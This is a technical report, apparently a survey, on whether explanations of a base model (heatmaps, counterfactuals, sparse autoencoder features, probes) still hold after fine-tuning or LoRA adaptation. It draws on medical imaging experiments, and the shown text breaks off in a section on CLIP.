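# Which explanations of a base model still hold after fine-tuning, and what must be shown again

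## What is fine-tuned, and what counts as explainability evidence?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network. For example, a developer can take a network that recognises everyday objects, train it further on chest X-rays, and obtain a diagnostic classifier from far fewer images than training from scratch would need. The network is called the base model before fine-tuning and the adapted model afterwards. One team's adapted model often becomes the next team's base model.

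Developers and researchers also study trained networks to find out how and why they produce their outputs. Explainability evidence is a finding from this work, together with the method and data that support it. It can be as small as a heatmap laid over one X-ray or as large as a chapter of a safety case, the structured argument a developer makes to justify deploying a system. Almost all such findings come from tests on one version of a network. After fine-tuning, some carry over, meaning they are also true of the adapted model. Others are false or uncertain for the adapted model, and the developer has to test again. Telling them apart requires knowing what fine-tuning changes inside a network and exactly what each finding means.

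### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a table of numbers (the weight matrix), applies a simple non-linear function such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the result to the next layer. In symbols, h = f(Wx), where x is the incoming list, W the weight matrix, f the non-linear function and h the outgoing list. The numbers in h, called activations, vary with the network's input, while the weights are the same for every input. Most explanations of a network's inner workings describe these activations.

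A training algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the gradient), and makes that change. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones.

Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention blocks, which use four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) to move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately.

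### Three ways to adapt a network

The lightest intervention replaces only the final layer of the network. In *The Utility of Feature Reuse*, Shadman, Murshed and colleagues (2020) used 230 labelled pictures to train networks to detect missile launchers in photographs. They started with six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each, they replaced the final layer, whose outputs stood for ImageNet's classes, with a new layer that had two outputs. They froze all the other layers, which means the training algorithm computed no gradients for them and left their weights unchanged. Training changed only the weights of the new output layer, which have no counterpart in the base model.

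Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If the base model's weights are Φ₀, the adapted model has Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. The usual reason for changing all the weights is to improve accuracy. When Shadman and colleagues unfroze all the layers, the validation accuracy of one network (VGG11) rose from 87–89% to 96–98%, though that of another (SqueezeNet) hardly changed. Their validation set held only about 46 pictures, so a single picture changes the accuracy by about two percentage points. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also reports a gain. An image transformer reached 73.83% accuracy with its inner layers frozen, and the same architecture reached 81.31% with those layers free to change.

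Many projects train a model first with its inner layers frozen, then with layers unfrozen. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained chest X-ray classifiers this way, with ten passes through the data in each stage. They call the frozen stage "transfer learning" and only the unfrozen stage "fine-tuning". Usage varies a good deal, so this report uses "fine-tuning" for all such training.

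Full fine-tuning becomes awkward when the network is very large, because every adapted copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had GPT-3 in mind, a language model with 175 billion weights. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrix W and learns the change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. In practice, developers also multiply BA by a constant to scale the update. An attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304 numbers, one for every 1,536 weights in W. B starts as all zeros, so at the first training step the adapted model is an exact copy of the base model.

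The weights that LoRA changes depend on which matrices the developer applies it to. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the feed-forward blocks frozen. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also adapts only attention matrices in its experiments, using rank 8 on the query and value matrices. *BaLoRA* (2026), by contrast, describes LoRA as adding the thin matrices to each linear layer. Identifying which weights changed therefore requires the list of target matrices, not just the fact that LoRA was used.

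The 98,304 trained values can shift all 151 million weights of the matrix when developers merge BA into W, as they usually do before putting the model to use. BA is low-rank but generally not sparse, because multiplying a tall thin table by a short wide one generally fills every cell of the result. The layers that LoRA skips keep their weights but receive different activations from the adapted layers before them. Subtracting BA from the merged matrix gives back W, so anyone who holds the adapter knows precisely how the two sets of weights differ.

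### Explanations of one output, and claims about a network

*When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification for neural networks, distinguishes explainability (why a network made a certain prediction) from interpretability (how the model works). People often confuse the two and use the terms inconsistently, but the difference matters a great deal once the weights change. An explanation of one output concerns a single event, whereas a claim about the network concerns everything it would do over some range of inputs.

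The most familiar explanation of a single output is the attribution map, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to that output. Grad-CAM, a standard method for images, takes the gradients of one class's score at the last convolutional layer (the last layer that keeps the image's spatial layout) and turns them into a coarse heatmap. For an X-ray that a network has labelled as COVID-19 pneumonia, the map might highlight the hazy patches in both lungs. Other methods make many small changes to the input and measure how the output changes, without using gradients.

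A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents the CADEX method and uses the example of a bank that classifies loan applicants with a neural network. A rejected applicant might learn from such an explanation that the bank would have approved a somewhat shorter loan.

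Unlike image classifiers, language models can produce stated reasoning, the steps a model writes out before giving its answer. For example, a model asked whether a train connection is feasible may list the arrival time, the walking time and the departure time before it concludes. This text reads like an explanation, but it is itself an output of the network. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the network computed, and reasoning can look sensible without being faithful.

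Claims about a network mostly concern its activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, summarised in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to separate these directions. For example, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies models trained on gene activity in single cells. Its SAE for one of them, Geneformer, takes an activation of 1,152 numbers, computes a strength for each of 4,608 candidate features, sets all but the 32 strongest to zero, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of the 32 matching directions. Training reduces the squared distance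 between the original and rebuilt activations. A researcher then names a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. In a language model, the resulting claim could be that feature 2,071 in layer 12 stands for legal language. Google's Gemma Scope 2 supplies ready-made SAEs for the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights, so a developer who adapts one of these models may have thousands of such features before doing any interpretability work.

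A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out an identifiable task. For example, a handful of attention components might find the one name in a sentence that has not yet been repeated and copy it to the output. To support the claim that a circuit carries out a task, researchers disable or swap its components and check that the behaviour changes as predicted.

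A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, one might collect activations from a middle layer for a thousand true and a thousand false statements, train a linear classifier to separate them, and use it to monitor the model. A probe that works shows that the information is present in that layer, but it takes further evidence to show that the network uses it.

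The two groups can overlap. After looking at a few hundred heatmaps, a developer may conclude that a classifier relies on the lungs and not on the hospital's marker in the corner of the film. That conclusion is a claim about the network, generalised from single outputs, and it is only as reliable as the selection of films.

### An item of evidence as a record

It helps to record each of these findings in four parts: the claim, the model, the inputs used to test it, and the method. For the heatmaps just described, the claim is that the pneumonia score depends on the lungs, the model is one saved set of weights, the inputs are several hundred X-rays from certain hospitals, and the method is Grad-CAM at a stated layer. People tend to remember only the claim, but whether it is true can depend on any of the other three.

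The CADEX study trained a neural network and a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the same loan data. Each explanation was a set of changes to an applicant's details that would flip the network's decision. For applicants whom both models classified alike, the study tested whether the same changes would also flip the forest's decision. On average 86.1% did, so about one explanation in seven was false of the forest. An explanation of one model's decision may therefore not hold for another model that makes the same decision. The 86.1% figure is not an estimate for fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned copy is presumably more similar to its base model than a random forest is to a neural network.

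The method entry matters just as much, because two explanation methods can disagree about which network's explanations are more stable. Elangovan and Ting compared heatmaps from the frozen and unfrozen stages of training, using X-rays that the networks classified correctly at both stages, and measured how far the highlighted areas overlapped (1 would be a perfect match). With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201, scoring 0.777 against 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, a method from the same family applied to the same networks and X-rays, InceptionV3 scored 0.643 and DenseNet201 scored 0.690. Recording that "the explanations were stable under fine-tuning" without naming the method is therefore close to meaningless.

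*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car manufacturing, counts scope as part of an explanation's completeness. Scope here means the conditions in which the explanation is valid with a given precision. Even carefully gathered evidence from one set of inputs doesn't show whether an explanation holds for others.

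Fine-tuning always changes the model entry. It usually changes the inputs too, because it uses new data. For example, a network that engineers explained on holiday photographs may now receive X-rays. If the output layer is replaced, the claim can refer to an output that no longer exists. Shadman and colleagues compared VGG11 heatmaps of launcher photographs before and after adaptation, and the bright areas moved from the background onto the launcher. They read this as a sign of improvement, which is reasonable but rests on only four pictures. However, the original ImageNet network had no launcher output, so its heatmaps must have explained some other class. The method entry looks safest for methods like Grad-CAM, which anyone can run again. Reusing SAEs and probes is less simple because they were trained on the base model's activations.

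### Why the question keeps coming up

Most networks in use have probably been adapted, although there seems to be no good count of deployed systems. The language models behind chat assistants are nearly all adapted, because developers first train a network to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. Elangovan and Ting write that transfer learning "dominates" in medical image classification. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models openly. Models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA and its relatives) had 8.8% of downloads in 2025, up from 0.7% in the years to 2022. Downloads don't measure deployment, and the category excludes ordinary full fine-tuning, so these figures are better evidence that adaptation is growing than of how common it is.

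Adapted models are also adapted again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of models on the same site. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, some fine-tuned and some only compressed. On average, a parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is about twice as long as its child's. Someone who adapts a model three or four generations removed from the original is therefore likely to find little documentation for that version, and any existing explanations will often be of an earlier model.

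Repeating the work for every descendant takes a lot of resources, although the computing time for a single small model is manageable. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that training 30 SAEs on two graphics processors took about 17 hours for a language model with 2 billion weights and about 60 hours for one with 9 billion. Storage can be the tighter limit. The Geneformer study saved 336.4 GB of activations to cover 18 layers of one modest network. Hu and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 plus a hundred LoRA adaptations of it would fit in about 354 GB, so adapting a model now takes far less storage than explaining it. These figures also leave out the time people spend inspecting features, naming them and testing whether the names are right, which a smaller adapter does not reduce.

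## Which explanations must survive a change of weights, and which need not?

A developer can use a list of the weights that changed, together with how networks compute, to identify some findings that don't need to be repeated. This requires no experiments.

### Layers before the first changed weight

If a developer freezes layers 1 to k and trains the rest, layer 1 keeps its weights and so produces the same activations for the same input. Layer 2 then receives the same activations and also keeps its weights, so its output is unchanged, and so on up to layer k. The base model can therefore be written as g(φ(x)) and the adapted model as g′(φ(x)), where φ is the frozen layers and g and g′ are the remaining layers before and after training.

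Any claim about φ alone therefore carries over exactly. If a neuron in layer 3 responded to curved edges in a thousand photographs, it still responds to them in those photographs. On the same inputs, an SAE trained on layer k reconstructs the layer's activations with the same error, and a probe on layer k gives the same output. Repeating these tests on the old inputs would only confirm that the weights were frozen.

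Some claims about what the whole network ignores also carry over. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that if φ doesn't respond to some part of the input, nothing built on φ can respond to it. For example, if the first step turns a photograph grey, no later layer can use its colours. In an extreme test, they kept an image network (VGG-16) intact up to layer 12 and gave all the later layers random weights. Lake surfaces, skin and grass had little relevance in the heatmaps before and after the change. However, most trained layers probably respond at least slightly to every pixel, so in practice this is usually only a tendency. The reverse doesn't follow either. If φ responds to the hospital's marker on an X-ray, the base model's later layers may ignore the marker while the adapted model's later layers use it.

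A layer that the developer believes is frozen can still change, though. Many vision networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations using a stored mean and variance. TensorFlow's *transfer learning* guide classes these two as non-trainable weights, which the layer updates by tracking its inputs during training. Depending on the software and its settings, these updates can continue in a supposedly frozen layer. *K for the Price of 1* (2018) reports that training only the final layer of one network gave 43.3% accuracy on aircraft pictures, and that readjusting the normalisation statistics as well lowered this to 38.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same readjustment raised accuracy from 45.0% to 57.2%. Some developers deliberately choose between the original and readjusted statistics, as in the medical networks of *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021).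 The safest check is to run a few dozen old inputs through the base and fine-tuned models and compare the activations, which should match up to rounding.

With LoRA, an adapted layer's output changes even though its original matrix is frozen. If every layer has an adapter, the changes start in layer 1, so the frozen-layer argument applies to almost none of the model.

Freezing a feature does not guarantee that its explanation holds on new inputs. Suppose a researcher named a frozen feature "dog fur" after looking at photographs. On an X-ray, the feature has exactly the strength it would have had in the base model, but nobody has tested whether the name fits there. The frozen features may also be inadequate for the new task. In *On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding* (2022), freezing two to four of a network's five convolutional layers did not reduce accuracy, but freezing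 all five lowered it from 86% to 80%. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues suggest in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that safety engineers may not need to assure frozen portions again, but this can only apply to what those portions compute, not to whether it is good enough for new data.

### The same features with a different explanation

A small example shows what can happen after the frozen layers. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden features, relu(x₁) and relu(x₂), where relu sets negative numbers to zero. Fine-tuning changes only the output weights:

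f(x) = 2·relu(x₁) + 0·relu(x₂)  (base model)

g(x) = 0.5·relu(x₁) + 1.5·relu(x₂)  (adapted model)

At the input (1, 1), both models output 2. Gradient-times-input, an attribution method, multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. The base model f has slopes 2 and 0, so its scores are (2, 0). The scores for the adapted model g are (0.5, 1.5). The base model's output depends entirely on x₁ and the adapted model's depends mostly on x₂, although the features and the prediction are the same.

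One might suspect the attribution method, but setting each input to zero gives the same picture:

| | Base model f | Adapted model g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient-times-input | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Output after setting x₁ to 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Output after setting x₂ to 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The two models agree whenever x₁ equals x₂. Suppose x₁ measures a shadow on the lung, x₂ measures the hospital's marker, and the two always appear together with equal strength in the test set. No accuracy test on that set could then distinguish the models. But on an X-ray with the marker and no shadow, f outputs 0 and g outputs 1.5, so the finding that "the network ignores the marker" is true of the base model but false of the adapted one.

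### Close outputs and distant gradients

A natural response is to demand that the two models' outputs are close on every possible input, and not just on the test set. Whether this is enough depends on the explanation method. Take any smooth function f of one number and let

g(x) = f(x) + 0.01·sin(1000x)

f and g differ by 0.01 sin(1000x), which is never more than 0.01 in size. Their slopes differ by 0.01 × 1000 × cos(1000x), which can be as large as 10. If f(x) = 2x, the gradient of f is 2 everywhere, while the gradient of g ranges from −8 to 12 and changes sign hundreds of times between x = 0 and x = 1. We therefore can't use a gradient-based explanation of f to infer the gradient of g.

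Methods that remove inputs and compare outputs are much more stable. The effect of replacing x by 0 is f(x) − f(0) in one model and g(x) − g(0) in the other. The models' outputs differ by at most 0.01 at each input, so the two effects differ by at most 0.02. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a general version of this bound in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. It covers both removing one input at a time and Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. If two models' outputs differ by at most ε everywhere, their vectors of scores for d inputs are at most 2√d·ε apart in Euclidean distance.

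A single input's score is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, so it can't move by more than 2ε. Two inputs therefore keep their order of importance if their scores are more than 4ε apart. With ε = 0.01, scores of 0.30 and 0.10 stay in order, while scores of 0.05 and 0.03 might swap. The limit on the whole map is useful for a loan model with twenty inputs. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input numbers, it is about 7.8, too loose to be of much use for a probability that can't exceed 1. Scoring a few large patches instead of individual pixels would lower the limit.

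"Everywhere" is a demanding condition, because removal methods create inputs that no camera or applicant would produce. In the example with the marker, removing x₁ turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), where the models no longer agree. Lin and colleagues give a formula for this case. Suppose the models agree to within ε on some region of inputs, and a fraction Q of the artificial inputs falls inside it. If no output is larger than B in size, the gap between the models after removal is at most

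ε·Q + 2B·(1 − Q)

With ε = 0.01, Q = 0.9 and B = 1, the limit is 0.209, about twenty times the gap on familiar inputs. Filling the removed parts with realistic values keeps the artificial inputs inside the region, but estimating those values is harder. Developers also normally measure the gap on a finite test set, so the largest gap they find may be smaller than the true maximum.

The problem is not limited to the sine wave. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class classifier, one can construct another that labels every input as the first does but has the gradients of an unrelated function, except close to the decision boundary (where the label switches). The construction shifts the unrelated function up or down in each region until it has the right sign. The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, but the paper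 also compares trained networks that differed in their random starting weights or in a single training example. On a credit-risk dataset, networks of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five most important input features. These networks were trained separately, so a fine-tuned copy should normally be closer to its base model than they were to each other.

### How far a low-rank update can reach

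With LoRA, a developer can calculate a limit on the change in one matrix's output. The adapted matrix turns x into Wx + BAx, and

‖BAx‖ ≤ σ₁(BA)·‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, which is the largest factor by which BA can stretch any vector. If σ₁(BA) is 0.1 and x has length 50, the output moves by at most 5.

This limit doesn't depend on the update's rank, and even a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large. A low rank does restrict the direction of the change, because BAx is always a combination of the r columns of B. If a probe reads the matrix's output along a direction w that is perpendicular to all of those columns, its reading for the same x stays exactly the same, however large the update is. Anyone who has the adapter can test for this by checking whether wᵀB is zero. It will rarely be exactly zero for a probe trained without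 regard to the adapter, but a very small value is still reassuring about that one matrix.

The limit does not cover the rest of the network, where later layers can magnify the change. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. These constants multiply across successive layers, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each could turn a change of 5 into one of more than 16,000. Real networks usually magnify changes far less than this worst case, but a safety argument that relies on the limit has to assume it.

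For transformers, even this calculation fails in general. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention compares positions by multiplying their activations together, so its sensitivity at one position can grow without limit as the activations at other positions spread out. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, adds that this sensitivity has a finite limit if the activations stay within a fixed distance of zero, but the limit increases with that distance and with the length of the text. A real model on real text therefore usually has some limit, but it is probably too loose to guarantee that an explanation of the model's output still holds after the weights change.

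### Evidence about the method

The evidence discussed so far is about a model, such as evidence that a classifier relies on the lungs. It usually depends on evidence about a method, such as evidence that Grad-CAM heatmaps respond to what a network has learned. Evidence about a method isn't tied to a single set of weights, but it doesn't necessarily hold after fine-tuning.

In the best-known test of this kind, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the attribution maps and compared them with the originals. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change greatly when the learned weights are replaced. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change greatly. Guided Backpropagation, which discards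 negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

A method that hardly responds to the weights will produce matching maps before and after fine-tuning, whatever changed inside the model, and a developer could easily mistake the match for evidence that the explanation still holds. Comparing the maps by eye isn't a reliable safeguard. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, they could still make out the bird in the gradient-times-input map, although the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after had dropped to about zero.

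The result of this test can depend on the task, as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argued that when a picture contains one centred object, trained and random networks may both highlight it, so similar maps don't prove that the method is at fault. They joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to label each pair by the item from one fixed group. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the test on ordinary photographs, passed on this task. It highlighted only the espresso in the fine-tuned network, but both halves in the original network and in a random one.

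Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence. Binder and colleagues show that maps made of random noise do very well on it, because two samples of noise don't resemble each other. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the test but better at identifying the regions whose removal changed the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. Randomising a layer changes it far more than fine-tuning does, so a method could respond to randomisation and still miss a subtle adjustment.

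A similar problem affects SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to pick out the words that activated the feature. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, even though the features differed. Features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A high score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the features reflect what the adapted model has learned.

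Proofs transfer best. For example, Shapley values give equal scores to any two models with identical outputs on all inputs, whatever their weights, so this remains true after fine-tuning. Experimental results about a method are only as general as the networks and data used to get them. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) ran its randomisation checks for vision transformers on pretrained models only, and it limits its conclusions to those models. Repeating such a check on an adapted model takes little compute, since that study used batches of just 32 images, so skipping it would be hard to justify when the task has changed.

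### Are small changes harmless?

Many practitioners would say most of this matters little in practice. Keras' *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* guide recommends a very low learning rate when unfreezing a network, so the weights may barely change. Lin and colleagues themselves expect attributions to stay similar after minimal changes such as accurate quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

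That is reasonable for quantisation, which is meant to leave the outputs unchanged. Developers fine-tune a model to change its outputs on at least some inputs, so ε is large by design on those inputs. The objection is stronger for inputs unrelated to the new task. Even there, a small change to the weights gives some protection, because producing the sine wave above would take very large weights somewhere in the network.

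But gradients can jump even when the weights hardly change. Consider relu(x) at x = 0.001, where the output is 0.001 and the slope is 1. If training shifts the function to relu(x − 0.002), the output falls by only 0.001, to 0, but the slope drops from 1 to 0. A large network has many such units, and some are always close to switching on or off. How much this happens in practice is an empirical question, but the heatmaps that Elangovan and Ting compared did shift on X-rays that the networks classified correctly both times.

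Counterfactual explanations are even more fragile, because they usually sit just past the decision boundary. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score above 5.00 and tells someone with a score of 4 how to reach 5.01. If fine-tuning moves the threshold to 5.02, that advice is wrong, although almost every other decision is the same. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) found in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that counterfactuals for deep networks often fail after such small changes. Asking applicants for a larger improvement, which earlier work had suggested as a safety margin, wasn't a reliable fix. Whether a counterfactual held depended on how confident the model was at the suggested point and how sharply its output varied nearby. The bank can at least test each piece of old advice easily, by running the suggested application through the adapted model.

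## Do explanations of single predictions still hold after fine-tuning?

A heatmap that a hospital saved before fine-tuning still describes how the base model classified a particular X-ray, but it may not describe the fine-tuned model's prediction on the same X-ray. The arguments about frozen layers and close outputs settle this only in special cases, so other cases need experiments. Few have been done so far, mostly on medical images.

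### The same X-rays before and after unfreezing

The most direct comparison is the two-stage chest X-ray experiment by Elangovan and Ting. They adapted three ImageNet networks (DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) to classify X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They saved one version of each network late in the frozen stage, after eight passes through the data, and another late in the unfrozen stage, after nineteen. They made heatmaps of the same test images with both versions.

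A heatmap can change simply because the prediction changed. To rule this out, the study used only the X-rays that all three networks classified correctly in both stages (2,430 of 3,354).

Their main measure is overlap IoU (intersection over union). They rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and counted every pixel above 0.2 as highlighted. If M₁ is the set of highlighted pixels before unfreezing and M₂ the set afterwards, then

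IoU = |M₁ ∩ M₂| / |M₁ ∪ M₂|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once. If the two highlighted areas are the same size, an IoU of 0.5 means they share two thirds of their pixels.

They also computed the correlation between the pixel values of the two maps, and measured how far the map's centre of mass moved, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

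| Method | Network | Overlap IoU | Correlation | Shift of centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.090 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.096 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.101 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | 0.136 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | 0.100 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | 0.138 |

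The maps shifted in all six cases, although every prediction stayed correct. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap under both methods, while the order of the other two networks depends on the method.

The paper focuses on how the results depend on the explanation method, but the choice of measure matters just as much. Measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods, and InceptionV3 is the least stable with LayerCAM. Two maps can cover nearly the same region while the brightest points inside it move, which lowers the correlation but not the overlap. A developer could reasonably use overlap to check whether the network still uses the lungs, but would need a finer measure to check whether it still uses a particular nodule.

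#### Why the ranking reverses

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both combine a late layer's feature maps with their gradients. LayerCAM multiplies each position in a feature map by the gradient at that position, whereas Grad-CAM++ gives each whole feature map a single weight. Elangovan and Ting suggest that InceptionV3's parallel branches, which process the image at several scales, can change partly independently during fine-tuning. The pattern within each branch would then stay stable while the balance between branches shifts, and the shift would affect only Grad-CAM++. They did not test this hypothesis.

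There is some reason to doubt the first half of this explanation. InceptionV3 normally ends by averaging each feature map over all positions and passing the averages to a linear layer. With that ending, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, so LayerCAM, like Grad-CAM++, gives each map a single weight. The two methods differ only in how they set these weights, with Grad-CAM++ giving relatively less weight to maps that already contribute a lot. The reversal could still come from a shift in the balance between feature maps, but not from differences between individual pixels' gradients.

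The averages also depend heavily on one rare disease. Elangovan and Ting weighted the classes so that rare ones would count as much as common ones, and tuberculosis, with 141 test images, received a weight of 0.528. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 scored 0.775 on tuberculosis and DenseNet201 scored 0.617. Multiplied by the weight, that difference is 0.083, which is more than the 0.078 gap between the two networks' averages. Without the weights, that gap shrinks to 0.019, but DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.127. Within individual classes, the ranking of the two networks changes between the methods only for pneumonia.

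So the reversal is narrower than it appears from the averages. The choice of method mattered most for InceptionV3's COVID-19 maps, where overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

#### Limits of the comparison

Both versions in this experiment have the new five-class output layer, so neither is the original ImageNet network. The results therefore measure the effect of unfreezing the other layers, not of the whole move from photographs to X-rays. The experiment also leaves out the 924 X-rays that at least one network got wrong in at least one stage, and heatmaps probably changed more on those.

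Elangovan and Ting report no repeated training runs either. Their ± values and significance tests describe variation between images. We don't know whether a second run with a different random seed would give the same ranking, or how much the maps from the two runs would differ. If maps from two runs of the same fine-tuning typically overlapped by only 0.7, an overlap of 0.7 with the earlier version's maps would be no lower than normal variation between runs.

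A baseline for unrelated maps would also help. Two random masks that each cover half the image have an expected IoU of about 0.33, since they share a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters. ResNet50V2's 0.383 could be close to chance if its highlighted areas are that large, but the paper doesn't report their size.

Even with these gaps, the experiment suggests that explanations can change while performance stays steady. DenseNet201's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, hardly changed (0.935 to 0.941), yet roughly 30% of the total area highlighted across the two maps appeared in only one of them. InceptionV3's F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.965, but its LayerCAM maps overlapped more than DenseNet201's.

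*When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), an April preprint on the same kind of five-class task, calls this "semantic drift", meaning systematic change in the attributions behind stable predictions. It isn't independent confirmation, because the same two researchers ran a similar comparison. A changed heatmap may reflect a change in what the network relies on, as the name assumes, or only a change in the gradients that the method uses. Overlap between heatmaps cannot distinguish the two.

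### Are the new maps better or worse?

Overlap measures only whether two maps agree. Judging which is better requires images where the location of the evidence is known.

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) made such images by adding artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults. Each image contained three to five lesions, either all round or all irregular, and a VGG-16 network had to tell which kind they were. To score a heatmap, the researchers took its n highest-scoring pixels, where n was the number of pixels the lesions covered, and calculated what fraction lay inside the lesions.

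They started from two base models, the usual ImageNet network and one they had trained to tell women's brain scans from men's. They retrained each on the lesion task to five different degrees, from one block of layers up to the whole network. For each degree, they trained 15 copies with different seeds and kept the most accurate few. They compared heatmaps on 2,371 images that all the selected models classified correctly.

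When only one or two blocks were retrained, the ImageNet network gave worse heatmaps than the brain-scan network with every attribution method. Retraining more blocks generally improved the maps, though with some methods the improvement levelled off or slightly reversed at four blocks. The ImageNet networks were more accurate, but among models of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans gave better maps with every method.

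These results are a reason not to treat every change in the heatmaps as damage. After a large change of domain, the adapted model's new heatmaps may well be more accurate than those from a lightly retrained version, in which case preserving the old pattern would be the wrong goal. The results also suggest that the base model still affects explanations after its influence no longer shows in accuracy.

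Two problems limit what a developer can learn from the benchmark. The methods section describes retraining the network from the input end, but the discussion makes more sense if the early layers were frozen. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how much of the network to retrain, but hardly any about which part. The lesions are also an imperfect standard for judging heatmaps. As Oliveira and colleagues note, a network can use the surrounding brain tissue to subtract background from the lesion area, and a heatmap that highlights that tissue would score badly even if it were faithful.

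In more recent results on one chest X-ray dataset, COVID-QU-Ex, whether starting from ImageNet weights improved explanations depended on the attribution method. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* includes two versions of ResNet-50, one of them labelled as starting from ImageNet weights, and measures what share of the top-ranked pixels falls in the annotated region. The ImageNet version scored higher with Grad-CAM (0.266 against 0.229) but lower with plain gradients (0.247 against 0.288). It also scored lower with integrated gradients (0.201 against 0.214), which average the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

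### Traces of the output layer and of earlier training

Replacing the output layer alone can change the maps, as in the two-input example with the lung shadow and the hospital marker. *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations* (Agarwal, 2023) tested this on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a doctor". The paper compared this original use with an adapted version that put a new linear layer, trained on labelled images, on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder.

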